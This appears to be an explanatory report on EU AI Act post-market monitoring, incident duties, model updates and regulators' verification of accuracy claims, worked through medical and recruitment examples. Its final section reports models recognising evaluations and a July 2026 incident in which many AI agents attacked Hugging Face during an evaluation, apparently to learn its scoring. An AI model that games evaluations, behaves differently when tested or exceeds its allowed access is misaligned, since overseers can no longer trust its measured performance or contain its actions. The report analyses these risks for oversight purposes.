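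The random examinations continue whether or not there is an alarm. Normally about four of the 3,964 unflagged patients have melanoma, so a monthly sample of 400 contains 0.4 cases on average and would contain three or more by chance about once in ten years. If the company treats three or more cases in a sample as a sign of drift, it would detect a fall in sensitivity to 45% after about two months, because each sample would then contain nearly three cases on average. A fall to only 85% would take about two years to detect.

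The registry would reveal that smaller fall after about 16 months, because the records take a year to arrive and the CUSUM then needs 3.7 months to detect it. By then the software would have missed about 55 more melanomas than usual. The company could shorten the delay by examining mainly patients whose scores were just below the decision threshold. If the 1,000 highest-scoring unflagged patients included three of the four missed melanomas, examining 400 of them each month would find 1.2 missed melanomas instead of 0.4. The company would still have to examine some patients with low scores, because drift may cause the software to give some melanomas very low scores.

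## What follows when performance falls or the model is updated

Suppose a dermatologist examines 400 patients whom the skin-lesion software did not flag and finds three melanomas, enough to trigger an alert under the company's monitoring plan. The company has to find the cause, decide whether doctors can keep using the software in the meantime, and fix it without creating a new fault. The AI Act divides this work between the company and the practices that use the software.

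### Duties after an alarm

Article 72 (reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*) requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime to check whether it still meets the high-risk requirements. The provider sets out how it will do this in a post-market monitoring plan, which forms part of the technical documentation. A medical device company may build the plan into the one it already has under device law.

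The data "may be provided by deployers", but this wording doesn't oblige a practice to send any. Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system on the basis of the instructions for use and, where relevant, to inform the provider. If the instructions mention only crashes and error messages, few practices will report a melanoma that the software missed. The company should ask for biopsy results in its instructions and contracts. A practice that has reason to think the software presents a risk, even when used as instructed, must stop using it and tell the provider and the market surveillance authority.

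A provider that has "reason to consider" that its system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and inform distributors and deployers, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 20 AI Act Corrective actions and duty of information*. This standard requires less than proof, so the provider can't wait until it is certain.

*Article 73*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. The provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes that the system probably caused it, and no later than 15 days after learning of it. The limit is ten days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. For medical devices, only breaches of fundamental rights law go through this procedure. A missed melanoma that seriously harms a patient is reported under device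 law instead.

Software that prioritises emergency calls falls under Annex III, so its provider would use the AI Act's procedure for reporting serious incidents. Suppose the software gives a heart attack a low priority and the caller dies. The Act defines a serious incident as an "incident or malfunctioning" that leads to such harm, and it has no exemption for errors within a declared rate, even if the provider had declared that the software misjudges 2% of urgent calls. The provider must also investigate, and until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could obscure the cause. It should therefore keep a copy of the faulty version before retraining.

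The July 2026 amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), changed these duties only slightly.

| Duty | Who has it | Change in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 72, monitoring plan | Provider | Guidance with a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, replaces a binding template |
| Article 26, monitoring in use | Deployer | Same text, but the Commission must now issue guidelines on it |
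| Article 20, corrective action | Provider | None |
| Article 73, serious incidents | Provider | Some providers report to the Commission's AI Office instead of a national authority |

The AI Office receives the reports of serious incidents if, for example, the same company developed both a recruitment system and the general-purpose model it is built on. The European Commission's guidance on incidents was due by 2 August 2025, but the draft, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), came out nearly eight weeks later.

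The amendment postponed only parts of Chapter III, so Articles 72 and 73 have applied since 2 August 2026, as Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including performance monitoring requirement* (2026) records. But they seem to cover almost no systems yet, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in the postponed part, and the exemption for products already on the market extends to these two articles.

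This exemption could discourage repairs. If the company launches its software in July 2028 and sensitivity falls in 2030, retraining the model might count as a significant change in design and bring the product under the whole Act. The amendment doesn't define such a change, so the company would have a legal reason to leave a drifting model alone. Device law would still require the company to correct an unsafe product, but no equivalent law covers CV-sorting software.

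### When a fall is a breach

Suppose the company declared a sensitivity of 92% and set its acceptance threshold at 85%. One month the software finds 42 of 50 melanomas, or 84%, which is below both. If its true sensitivity is still 92%, the chance of a month at least this bad is 4.4%, or about one every two years. The company has to investigate, but the result alone doesn't show a breach.

Over a year, the software finds 528 of 600 melanomas, or 88%. If the true sensitivity were 92%, a result this low would occur in fewer than one year in 1,000, so the declared figure is almost certainly wrong. The lower confidence bound is still above 85%, so the software remains accurate enough for its purpose if the company's argument for 85% was sound. But the instructions for use now overstate its sensitivity, and the company has to correct them. It is unclear whether a four-point drop also violates the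 duty to perform "consistently". The company would be in a stronger position if it had stated in advance how much variation it considered acceptable.

Third, the patients may have changed. Suppose that in the original test the software found 194 of 200 advanced melanomas (97%) and 82 of 100 early ones (82%), for an overall sensitivity of 92% (276 of 300). A public campaign then persuades people to see a doctor sooner, and two thirds of the melanomas are now early. Overall sensitivity falls to 87%, although the software detects each kind as well as before.

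A changed population explains the fall but doesn't excuse it. If the intended purpose covers all adults with a suspicious mole, patients with early melanomas are among those the product is for, and an awareness campaign is foreseeable. In general, if a share e of melanomas are early,

overall sensitivity = 97% − 15% × e,

which reaches 85% when 80% of melanomas are early. Beyond that point the software no longer meets its acceptance threshold, whatever the cause.

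The company could include a declaration in its instructions that gives the software version, the decision threshold, the cameras and the kind of practice. To be useful, the declaration should also state that the software found 276 of 300 melanomas, with a lower bound of about 89%, and that it found 97% of advanced melanomas and 82% of early ones. It should add that practices can expect the software to find less than 85% of melanomas if more than four in five are early. A practice could then compare those conditions with its own.

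Article 13 requires the provider to state the accuracy that the deployer can expect, so the conditions attached to that figure should cover the system's whole intended use. A provider could promise 92% accuracy only for sharp photographs taken by trained staff in good light, and then blame every failure on the practice. That figure wouldn't satisfy Article 13 if an ordinary practice couldn't meet those conditions.

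European device law already has a statistical trigger of this kind. The Medical Devices Regulation requires manufacturers to report a statistically significant increase in certain less serious incidents and expected side effects, compared with the frequency in their technical documentation, if the increase could upset the balance of benefit and risk. The AI Act has no similar rule, so providers outside medicine have to set their own trigger.

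Statistical significance is a poor guide to when patients need protection, though. Three melanomas among 400 unflagged patients suggest there were about 30 among all 3,964 patients the software did not flag that month. If the software found 46 melanomas, its estimated sensitivity is about 61%. That estimate is very imprecise, but it is enough reason to ask doctors to examine every patient independently while the company investigates. Waiting a year for better numbers would leave patients at risk of missed melanomas.

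### Choosing a response

The right fix depends on why performance fell. A broken data feed only needs repairing, and a company can go back to the previous version if its own update caused the fall, but other causes are harder to fix.

| Response | When it helps | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibration | The software ranks lesions well, but its probabilities are too high or too low | Other systems that use the scores may fail |
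| New decision threshold | One kind of error has become too common | The other kind becomes more common |
| Retraining | Cameras, patients or diagnostic criteria have changed | The average improves while a group does worse |
| Narrower use | The failure is confined to one camera or group | Excluded patients lose the product, or doctors ignore the limit |
| Return to a manual process | The cause is unknown or the danger is serious | Doctors may have too little time or practice |
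| Withdrawal or recall | No adequate repair is available | Every site loses the system, including those where it works |

Recalibration can disrupt other systems that use a model's scores, even though it looks like the safest change because it corrects the probabilities and usually leaves the ranking of patients as it was. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a hypothetical hospital where one system estimates each patient's risk before surgery. A second system uses that estimate to advise on anaesthesia, and a third uses it to set alert thresholds on the ward, with looser ones for low-risk patients. The supplier of the first system recalibrates it on newer data, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The ward system now receives scores outside the range its own supplier tested and may miss patients who are getting worse, although nobody has changed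 it. Article 72 requires providers to analyse interactions with other AI systems "where relevant", but the first supplier may not know which other systems use its scores.

Changing the decision threshold is quick and needs no retraining. In the earlier example with 10,000 patients, lowering the threshold raised sensitivity from 85% to 90% but caused 990 more false alarms. Changing the threshold can't help if the model can no longer distinguish melanomas from harmless moles in images from the new camera.

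Retraining can do the most good and also the most hidden damage. Suppose 95% of melanoma patients have light skin and 5% have dark skin, and the old model has a sensitivity of 85% in both groups. The company retrains on recent photographs, few of them of dark skin. Sensitivity rises to 91% on light skin and falls to 65% on dark skin, so the overall figure is

0.95 × 91% + 0.05 × 65% = 89.7%.

The average has improved by almost five points, but the share of melanomas missed on dark skin has risen from 15% to 35%. The company should require the new version to pass in each important group, with enough cases in each to detect such a drop in performance, and keep the old version if the new one fails.

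When the system fails on photographs from one type of phone, narrowing its use is often the right response. The software should then reject photographs from that phone, because a warning buried in the instructions won't stop a busy nurse from using it. If the company instead excludes a group of patients, it reduces the risk of a false all-clear but leaves those patients with whatever care they had before.

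Switching off software that has fallen below its acceptance threshold isn't automatically safe. If family doctors alone find 80% of melanomas, software whose sensitivity has fallen to 83% still finds more than they do, even if it is below the threshold. The company could keep it running as a second check, with a warning, until the repair is ready. The case for keeping it running fails if doctors rely on its all-clear, or if nobody knows how far sensitivity will fall. If the software is switched off, practices need enough appointments and doctors who have kept up their skills.

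Under the Act, withdrawal keeps further copies off the market, while recall takes copies already in use out of service. A dangerous fault in installed software calls for a recall, or for the company to disable the software remotely, because withdrawal alone would leave existing practices with the fault.

### When an update needs a new assessment

A repaired system may need a new conformity assessment. The Act requires one after a "substantial modification", which it defines, according to Schnurr, as a change that the initial conformity assessment did not foresee or plan and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or modifies the intended purpose. The requirement applies even if the current deployer continues to use the system, according to myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, a reproduction of the provision.

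The definition applies whether or not the change is an improvement, and narrowing the intended purpose also counts as modifying it. The European Commission's *Recital 128* is broader and refers to any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system. Retraining can always affect accuracy, so on a literal reading almost every unplanned retraining would require a new assessment.

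Schnurr points to a more practical test in the Commission's guide to EU product rules, known as the Blue Guide. A change is substantial if it calls for extra safeguards because the product has moved beyond what the manufacturer first assessed, poses a new kind of danger or has become riskier. By that test, excluding a phone that causes problems would not normally be substantial, but adding a function that recommends treatment would be. Under the Blue Guide, manufacturers also don't have to repeat tests on aspects that the change doesn't affect.

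It remains unclear how to classify many ordinary updates. Schnurr gives the example of software that ranks job applicants. The employer might retrain it on the last twelve months of applications or lower the shortlist cut-off through a vendor-provided setting, or the vendor might replace the underlying language model. Each change could affect who gets an interview. Schnurr doesn't classify these updates but asks the Commission for criteria and worked examples, which the Commission's planned guidelines could supply.

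The cut-off seems the easiest of the three. If the vendor tested a range of settings and the employer stays within it, the change was foreseen in the assessment. An employer that goes outside the range may be making a substantial modification, which would make it the provider, with all of a provider's duties. Vendors could prevent this by locking the setting to the range they tested.

Article 43(4) contains an exception for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial if the provider predetermined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The provision doesn't mention a fixed model that the company retrains once a year. But the general definition of a substantial change excludes any change foreseen or planned in the initial assessment, so a planned retraining probably qualifies too. Schnurr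 reads the law this way in the hospital example, where the recalibration followed a change plan declared in advance.

The harder question is how specific the plan has to be. A sentence such as "We will retrain the model from time to time to improve it" covers any update without committing the company to anything. Schnurr notes that providers can choose strategically how broad to make the initial assessment, since a broad one spares them later reassessments. A notified body should accept a plan only if the plan would rule out some updates. For the skin-lesion software, the plan could allow retraining on photographs from supported phones, provided that the lower bound for sensitivity stays above 85% and each skin-type group meets its own minimum.

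### Change plans in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has set out such plans in more detail. Congress gave it explicit authority over "predetermined change control plans" in December 2022, and the agency issued final guidance for AI software in December 2024. If the FDA authorises a plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make the changes described in the plan without a new submission for each one.

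A plan begins with a description of the modifications that is specific enough for someone to check. The company might list support for two new phones and a yearly retraining, but a new disease would fall outside the plan. A modification protocol then explains how the company will collect data, retrain, test against fixed acceptance criteria, release the update and inform users. Finally, an impact assessment compares the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together. The combined effect matters because five updates that each lower sensitivity by one percentage point can reduce it from 88% to 83%. Comparing every version with the original as well as with its predecessor would reveal this decline.

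One example is Caption Guidance, which helps nurses and other staff without specialist training to take ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020 with a plan for future modifications, almost three years before Congress legislated for such plans. In 2025, still only a small minority of authorised AI devices had one. To judge how well the plans work, outsiders would need to know how many updates failed the protocol and how the released ones performed, but manufacturers record the changes made under a plan in their own quality systems.

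The American and European approaches are similar in principle but differ in who reviews the plan. In the US, the FDA reviews it. In the EU, a notified body would review the skin-lesion company's plan, but providers of most Annex III systems, including CV-sorting software, assess their own products. Such a provider can write a permissive plan, approve it and rely on it for years before an authority sees it.

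A manufacturer can't tell from a change plan when its device needs an update. On 30 September 2025, the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real-world use. In the request, which created no new duties, the agency asked which metrics and data sources work, what should trigger a response, and how users' behaviour affects the results.

### Feedback loops

Another danger of retraining on data from use is that the software's own decisions determine which data exist. Consider 1,000 patients with an unusual pale lesion, 40 of whom have melanoma, a true risk of 4%. The software flags a random half of them. Doctors biopsy those 500 patients and find 20 melanomas. The practice records the other 500 lesions as harmless without a biopsy.

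The company's data now contain 20 melanomas among 1,000 pale lesions, so the retrained model learns a risk of 2%. Suppose the share it flags is proportional to the risk it has learned, and the same number of patients come in each year.

| Year | Learned risk | Flagged | Melanomas found | True sensitivity | Risk in the new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 500 | 20 of 40 | 50% | 2% |
| 2 | 2% | 250 | 10 of 40 | 25% | 1% |
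| 3 | 1% | 125 | 5 of 40 | 12.5% | 0.5% |

The records show no problem because they include only melanomas that the software flagged, so its measured sensitivity is 100% each year. Some of the patients it missed will later go to hospital with a visible tumour, but often to one that doesn't report to the company.

Checking a random sample of unflagged patients breaks the loop. If a dermatologist examines 50 of the 500 unflagged patients in the first year, she will find two melanomas on average. Each counts as ten, which gives an estimated 20 melanomas among the unflagged patients. Adding the 20 found among the flagged patients makes 40, and the retrained model learns the correct risk of 4%. Leaving out the patients without a biopsy would also give 4% here, but only because the software flagged at random. Real software flags the more suspicious lesions, so the remaining data would overstate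 the risk.

Treatment can also create a feedback loop. In the earlier example of septic shock, early treatment reduced the number of cases among 100 flagged patients from 40 to 20. If the hospital recalibrates the model on these outcomes, similar patients will get a predicted risk of 20% instead of 40%. With an alert threshold of 30%, they would not trigger an alert and might not receive the treatment that had protected earlier patients.

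In the text published by the European Commission, the duty in Article 15(4) to limit feedback loops covers only systems that "continue to learn" after release. A company that retrains offline every January could argue that its product doesn't learn in use. The table would look the same either way, so the distinction makes little technical sense. An authority could also object under Article 10, on data quality, because a record of "harmless" that nobody has checked is a poor label.

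### When a supplier changes the model

Some providers don't control the model their system uses. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with an Italian bank's AI developers and compliance staff to examine recruitment software built on another company's general-purpose model. The model reads CVs and job descriptions, scores applicants and helps produce a shortlist. The software's provider is responsible for meeting the high-risk requirements, but Punzi and colleagues find that it may struggle to get the technical information it needs before release and during use.

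The amended Article 25(4) helps somewhat. The provider and its supplier must specify in a written agreement what information, technical access and other assistance the supplier will give, and the paragraph now expressly names AI models. Its exemption for free and open-source components doesn't cover general-purpose models. However, the paragraph sets no notice period for changes and no minimum time a supplier must keep a version available. The provider has to negotiate both, and a small software company has little bargaining power against a large AI developer.

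Version pinning means requesting one dated version of the model instead of the newest one. This prevents announced upgrades from reaching applicants untested. It doesn't guarantee identical behaviour, because the supplier may change the hardware, the numerical precision or a safety filter around the same model. The provider should therefore run a fixed set of test cases on the pinned version at regular intervals.

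Before moving to a new version, the provider can run a regression test, running both versions on the same cases to find answers that have become wrong. Suppose both versions extract years of experience from 1,000 CVs, and each gets 900 right, for an accuracy of 90%. But the new version gets 60 CVs wrong that the old one got right, and corrects 60 others.

| Applicants | Right with old version | Newly wrong | Newly right | Right with new version |
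|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50 | 180 of 200 (90%) | 40 | 10 | 150 of 200 (75%) |
| 50 or under | 720 of 800 (90%) | 20 | 50 | 750 of 800 (94%) |
| All | 900 of 1,000 (90%) | 60 | 60 | 900 of 1,000 (90%) |

Average accuracy is unchanged, but accuracy for older applicants has fallen seriously, perhaps because the new version handles long CVs badly. A regression test should therefore limit the number of newly wrong answers in each group. The test covers only the cases in the test set, so the provider also needs to run the new version on current applications, without using its results, before it affects anyone.

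A provider can pin a model version only until the supplier retires it. If the supplier gives six months' notice but the provider needs nine to test a replacement and reassess the system, the provider has no assessed product for three months. Meanwhile, employers would have to read the CVs themselves. A provider can reduce this risk by keeping a second model tested and ready, preferably from another supplier.

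The provider could also try to cover model replacements in its initial assessment. Schnurr thinks whether a replacement is substantial depends on whether the assessment anticipated it. The provider can set the tests in advance, but it can't describe the performance of a model that doesn't exist yet. A plan to adopt any future model that passes would be easier to defend for a narrow task with reliable labels, such as extracting years of experience, than for scoring applicants, which has no such labels.

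A provider that runs an openly available model on its own computers avoids forced retirement of the model. But it has to pay for the hardware and fix security faults itself, and the model can still become less accurate as jobs and CVs change.

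## How regulators could verify the claims

Suppose the instructions for the skin-lesion software state a sensitivity of 90%, and an official has to decide whether to believe it. The company is claiming that it ran the test as described, on the version it sells, and that the result is statistically sound rather than due to chance or the best of several attempts. A doctor who reads the instructions will also assume that the software finds about 90% of melanomas in practices like hers.

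One of these claims can be true while another is false. A company may accurately report that its system found 18 of 20 melanomas, but 20 cases are too few to support a 90% detection rate. Finding 270 of 300 would be enough, but if all 300 were advanced melanomas, the result would be little evidence of how well the system detects early ones.

| Claim | Evidence that bears on it | What that evidence leaves open |
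|---|---|---|
| The company ran the test as described | Dated plan, software version, result for each case, a rerun | Whether the cases were numerous or typical enough |
| The result is statistically sound | Numbers of cases and patients, number of attempts, confidence bounds | Whether ordinary patients resemble the test cases |
| The software performs that way in use | New cases from practices, follow-up of unflagged patients | Why performance differs from the test |

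### Checks before the product goes on sale

For most uses listed in Annex III, nobody outside the company checks these claims before the sale. The European Commission's text of *Article 43* requires self-assessment for CV-sorting, exam scoring, credit scoring and every other listed use except biometrics. The Act's Annex VI, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, sets out the steps. The provider confirms that its quality management system meets the Act, examines its technical documentation, and verifies that its design process and monitoring match that documentation.

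The Commission may later require outside assessment for these uses. It would have to consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. The effect of self-assessment is hard to judge from files that only the provider has examined.

Biometric systems will need a notified body to assess them if the standards are still missing. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, the market surveillance authority does this instead. An authority that later doubts the accuracy of police face recognition could therefore be investigating a product it approved itself.

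The European Commission's *Annex VII* gives the skin-lesion company's notified body full access to the training, validation and test data where it needs them. The body can demand further evidence or tests, and it must carry out adequate tests itself if the company's tests don't satisfy it. It can examine the trained model and its parameters only after all other reasonable means have proved insufficient.

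The July 2026 amendment, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, added periodic audits for medical devices and other products in Section A of Annex I. Notified bodies may retest software during these audits, but the wording covers only systems with a certificate issued under Annex VII. Medical devices get their certificates under device law, so a company could argue that the retesting power doesn't apply to its device. A notified body would probably retest anyway, because legislators evidently wanted the audits to cover devices.

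### Powers after the sale

Market surveillance authorities check products already on sale. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 74*, the medical device authority would normally supervise the skin-lesion software, and the financial supervisor would handle a bank's credit scoring. The data protection authority, or a body that meets similar conditions, supervises police systems.

The authority gets full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and test data, remotely where appropriate. EU product law also lets it buy samples under a cover identity and reverse-engineer them. An official could therefore subscribe to the skin-lesion software as an ordinary medical practice would and test it on photographs.

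Source code is harder to obtain. The authority has to show that it needs the code to assess compliance, and that tests and checks based on the provider's data and documents have been exhausted or proved insufficient. A neural network's code is of little use without the weights, the numbers learned in training. Annex VII mentions trained models and their parameters, but Article 74 mentions only source code, so it is unclear whether a market surveillance authority can demand the weights. It could try to use its general power to require access to software embedded in a product.

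An authority without its own laboratory can turn to an EU testing support structure, which tests products and gives authorities independent technical advice. Article 84 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to designate at least one. Equality bodies can ask a market surveillance authority to organise a test if the documents are not enough to show whether a system, such as CV-sorting software, discriminates.

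A provider that breaks the accuracy requirement risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for giving an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request is €7.5 million or 1%, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Chapter XII*. For smaller companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts. A start-up with a turnover of €2 million would pay at most €60,000 for the inaccurate product and €20,000 for the misleading answer, so it would probably worry more about being ordered to withdraw the product.

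### How ready the authorities are

Member states had to designate their market surveillance authorities by 2 August 2025, and the European Commission can take legal action against those that didn't. According to the Future of Life Institute, the arrangements were clear in nine countries, partly clear in 12 and unclear in six on 17 June 2026. The European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026) records that countries were still presenting their work on these appointments on 18 November.

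Ireland, one of the first countries to be ready, divided the work among some 15 authorities, Euronews reported in September 2025, while Germany plans to concentrate it at its network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. In *KI-MIG*, the TÜV-Verband welcomes the German plan and calls for capable authorities to be built up quickly, although the association represents testing companies that could gain business from stricter checks. Sector authorities know their products better than a central regulator does, but 15 of them can hardly each employ people who can design a retest. They will need a shared laboratory or the EU's testing support.

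The Act requires national authorities to have adequate technical, financial and human resources, but it sets no minimum number of staff (ai-act-law.eu, *Designation of national competent authorities and single points of contact*). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU's evaluation unit has 36 people. That unit deals with frontier models, so the figure doesn't show how many national officials can test medical or recruitment software. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) describes criticism of the Commission in October over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

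Notified bodies that already assess medical devices and similar products must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the high-risk rules apply to those products. Each designation will list the types of AI system that the body may assess. In 2025, some member states were late in appointing the authorities that designate these bodies, according to Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations*. If many bodies apply at the last moment, the skin-lesion company may struggle to find a designated one in time.

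The EU database of Annex III systems is late too. Providers will have to register most of these systems and upload their instructions for use, except in policing and migration. An official or a journalist could then compare the declared accuracy of rival CV-sorting products in one place. The Commission now expects to open the database in the second half of 2027, according to *EU’s high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027* (Henning, 2026). Henning points out that the amendment didn't postpone the separate duty to register, so companies may have had to register since 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply yet, so there is probably nothing to register.

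### A list of checks and its first trial

In December 2025, Buscemi and colleagues published a scheme that officials could use to check compliance. It divides the Act's duties into 11 requirements and 48 sub-requirements, and assigns them 66 verification activities. Each activity is either a control, which examines a process or document, or a test, which examines how the system behaves. The scheme also records whether each activity concerns the data, the model, the company's processes or the final product.

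Only 13 of the 66 activities are tests. Those for Article 15 include stress testing, drift detection and simulated attacks, but in several of them the official only confirms that the provider did the testing and takes no new measurements. The only activity listed under accuracy concerns calibration, meaning whether the model's confidence matches its performance. In the earlier example, a program that gave everyone a 1% risk would pass that check without identifying anyone with the disease. Another activity covers performance evidence in the technical documentation, but no activity explicitly requires an independent measurement of sensitivity.

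Buscemi and colleagues tried the scheme on software that Scania, a Swedish truck maker, is developing to detect cyberattacks on a vehicle's internal network. They record that Scania tested early models under heavy simulated traffic and with synthetic attacks, and that low-confidence alerts go to a human. Other entries are recommendations, such as writing a datasheet for the training data. The paper reports no detection or false-alarm rates, so the trial shows that the scheme can organise evidence, but not whether it would expose a false accuracy claim.

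### Ways to check a declared figure

The costs in this table are rough estimates for the skin-lesion software.

| Method | Cost | Access needed | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of the test record | Days of expert time | Test plan, result for each case, datasets | Hidden attempts and invented results |
| Rerun of the provider's test | Low | Software and the provider's test data | Untypical cases and wrong labels |
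| Independent hidden test | High, because it needs new biopsied lesions | Ability to run the software | Conditions absent from the new cases |
| Field sample from logs | High, because patients need follow-up | Logs and medical records | Anything the logs omit, and small falls in sensitivity |
| Deployer reports | Very low | Contact with practices | Errors that nobody notices or reports |
| Cryptographic proof | Heavy computing | A commitment to the model, but not its weights | Untypical cases and wrong labels |

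In an audit, a regulator compares the dated test plan with a file that lists the software's score and the correct label for each case. The regulator can recalculate the sensitivity and its confidence bound from this file in minutes. If the regulator also has the training data, they can search for patients who appear in both the training and test sets.

A rerun can expose a false record. If the company reported detecting 270 of 300 melanomas and the rerun finds 262, chance is unlikely to explain the gap, because an ordinary classifier's scores don't vary between runs. The company may have tested another version. To check this, the official can compare the files' hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anything in the file changes. Even if the rerun matches the reported result exactly, it adds no evidence about how the classifier performs on other patients.

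A hidden test provides that evidence because the company has never had access to the test cases. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tests face recognition this way. Developers send it compiled software, which it runs on images they never receive. If the authority instead sends its photographs to the company's server, the company can keep them, so the authority shouldn't use them again.

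Collecting new melanoma cases is expensive because the disease is rare. An archive of biopsies would supply cases faster, but it contains only lesions that a doctor found suspicious, and these may also be easier for the software to detect.

Field samples show how the software performs on the patients it is used for. The official draws cases at random from the logs, including some that the software didn't flag, and finds out what happened to the patients. But the Act requires companies and practices to keep logs for only six months unless the intended purpose or another law requires longer. Cancer registry records in the earlier monitoring plan took a year to arrive, so the authority would have to arrange for practices to keep the logs until the records arrive.

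Reports from practices are useful as warnings but can't establish the miss rate. Suppose the software assesses 600 melanomas a year and practices report 30 misses. Its sensitivity would be 95% if they reported every miss, 90% if they reported half, and 80% if they reported a quarter.

Cryptographic proofs let an authority check claims about a model that the provider won't hand over. The provider first publishes a commitment, a code that fixes the weights without revealing them. The authority then supplies test cases. The provider runs the model on them and produces a proof that the outputs came from the committed weights, which the authority can check without obtaining the weights. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) proposes attaching such proofs to published performance figures.

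Producing the proofs takes much more computing than running the model. In *zkCNN*, Liu, Xie and Zhang (2021) needed 88 seconds to prove one prediction by an image classifier with 15 million parameters, but checking the proof took under a tenth of a second. At that speed, 300 images of the same size, 32 by 32 pixels, would take about seven hours to prove. If proving time grew in proportion to the number of pixels, 300 photographs of 224 by 224 would take about 15 days, though newer methods are faster.

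The proof applies to the committed model, which may not be the one that medical practices use. For the skin-lesion software, a notified body that can run a copy of the product and compare hashes gets much the same assurance with less work. Cryptography is more useful when a provider rents its model from a supplier that refuses to share it.

### A retest of the 90% claim

Suppose the authority tests the software on 100 new melanomas collected under the conditions that the company declared. If the true sensitivity is 90%, as declared, the software has a 4.0% chance of finding 84 or fewer of them and a 7.3% chance of finding 85 or fewer. An exact binomial test at the 5% level would therefore reject the declared sensitivity if the software found 84 melanomas, but not if it found 85.

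The retest has only a 43% chance of catching software whose true sensitivity is 85%. If the true sensitivity is 80%, the chance is 87%. More cases help considerably:

| Melanomas in the retest | Refuted if the software finds | Chance of catching 85% | Chance of catching 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 or fewer | 21% | 56% |
| 100 | 84 or fewer | 43% | 87% |
| 200 | 172 or fewer | 68% | 99% |
| 300 | 260 or fewer | 81% | Over 99% |

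Passing the retest doesn't confirm the declared sensitivity of 90%. If the software detects 85 of 100 positive cases, the one-sided 95% lower bound on its sensitivity is about 78%. A company that had to prove a sensitivity above 85% would fail on the same result. The outcome therefore depends on whether the authority has to refute the declared figure or the company has to support it. The Act requires the technical documentation to demonstrate compliance, which suggests that the company has to produce good evidence first. An authority could then object that a test was too small without proving that the software is worse than declared.

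If the authority mislabels some of its test cases, a product can fail even though its accuracy claims are true. Suppose five of the authority's 100 "melanomas" are really harmless moles. Software with a true sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80% would correctly leave most of those five unflagged, so its chance of flagging 84 or fewer of the 100 would rise from 4% to about 25%. At least two pathologists should therefore confirm each label before the retest, without knowing what the software found.

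The authority's test also has to use the same mix of cases as the company's. If it tests mainly early melanomas, which the software finds less often, it could get a lower figure than the company declared even if the company reported its own test truthfully. The authority should report results by stage to show whether the software or the mix of cases explains the difference.

If an authority retests 50 products that all have exactly the declared sensitivity, about two will fail by chance. The authority could then retest the failed products on 300 new melanomas. A product with the declared sensitivity would fail both retests less than once in 500 times. Software with a true sensitivity of 80% would fail both about 87% of the time, but software at 85% would do so only about 35% of the time, so this procedure is much better at catching large exaggerations than small ones.

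### How a provider could game the checks

The simplest way to make a system look more accurate is to run many tests and report only the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its language models on a popular ranking site before it released Llama 4. The skin-lesion company could do the same with its own test set and submit only one report. An official should therefore ask in writing how many versions the company tested, on which cases and with what results. The company may have left this out of its documentation, but it can be fined for giving a false answer to a direct request.

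Leaked cases are harder to notice. Suppose 50 of the 100 melanomas in the authority's retest have leaked to the company, which has trained its software on them. The software finds all 50, plus 40 of the other 50, so its sensitivity appears to be 90% when the true figure is 80%. The authority can guard against this by adding new cases to every retest and comparing the software's results on the new and old cases. If the 50 cases that didn't leak were new, chance alone would put all ten misses among them less than once in 1,000 times.

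A company can also tune its software to a test without having the cases, if it can submit repeated versions and learn each score. The evidence from image classifiers is fairly reassuring. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected new photographs to match a test set that researchers had reused for years. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models that did best on the old photographs generally did best on the new ones. They concluded that the drop was more likely due to slightly harder photographs than to tuning. But that test set had 50,000 photographs, and it is much easier to tune software to a test set of 100 melanomas. An authority should limit the number of attempts and publish only whether a version passed.

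A general-purpose model may also recognise a test and behave differently. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) found that the best model distinguished tests from real use with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. The models it tested are now old, and newer ones are more likely to suspect a test.

Models can also interfere with an evaluation. In July 2026, an OpenAI system hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation organisation METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack during a cybersecurity evaluation. Their main aim seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

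A narrow classifier can't do any of this. The skin-lesion network turns a photograph into a score. It has no internet access and no plan that a test could affect. It may still do better on test photographs by accident, for example because they all contain a ruler.

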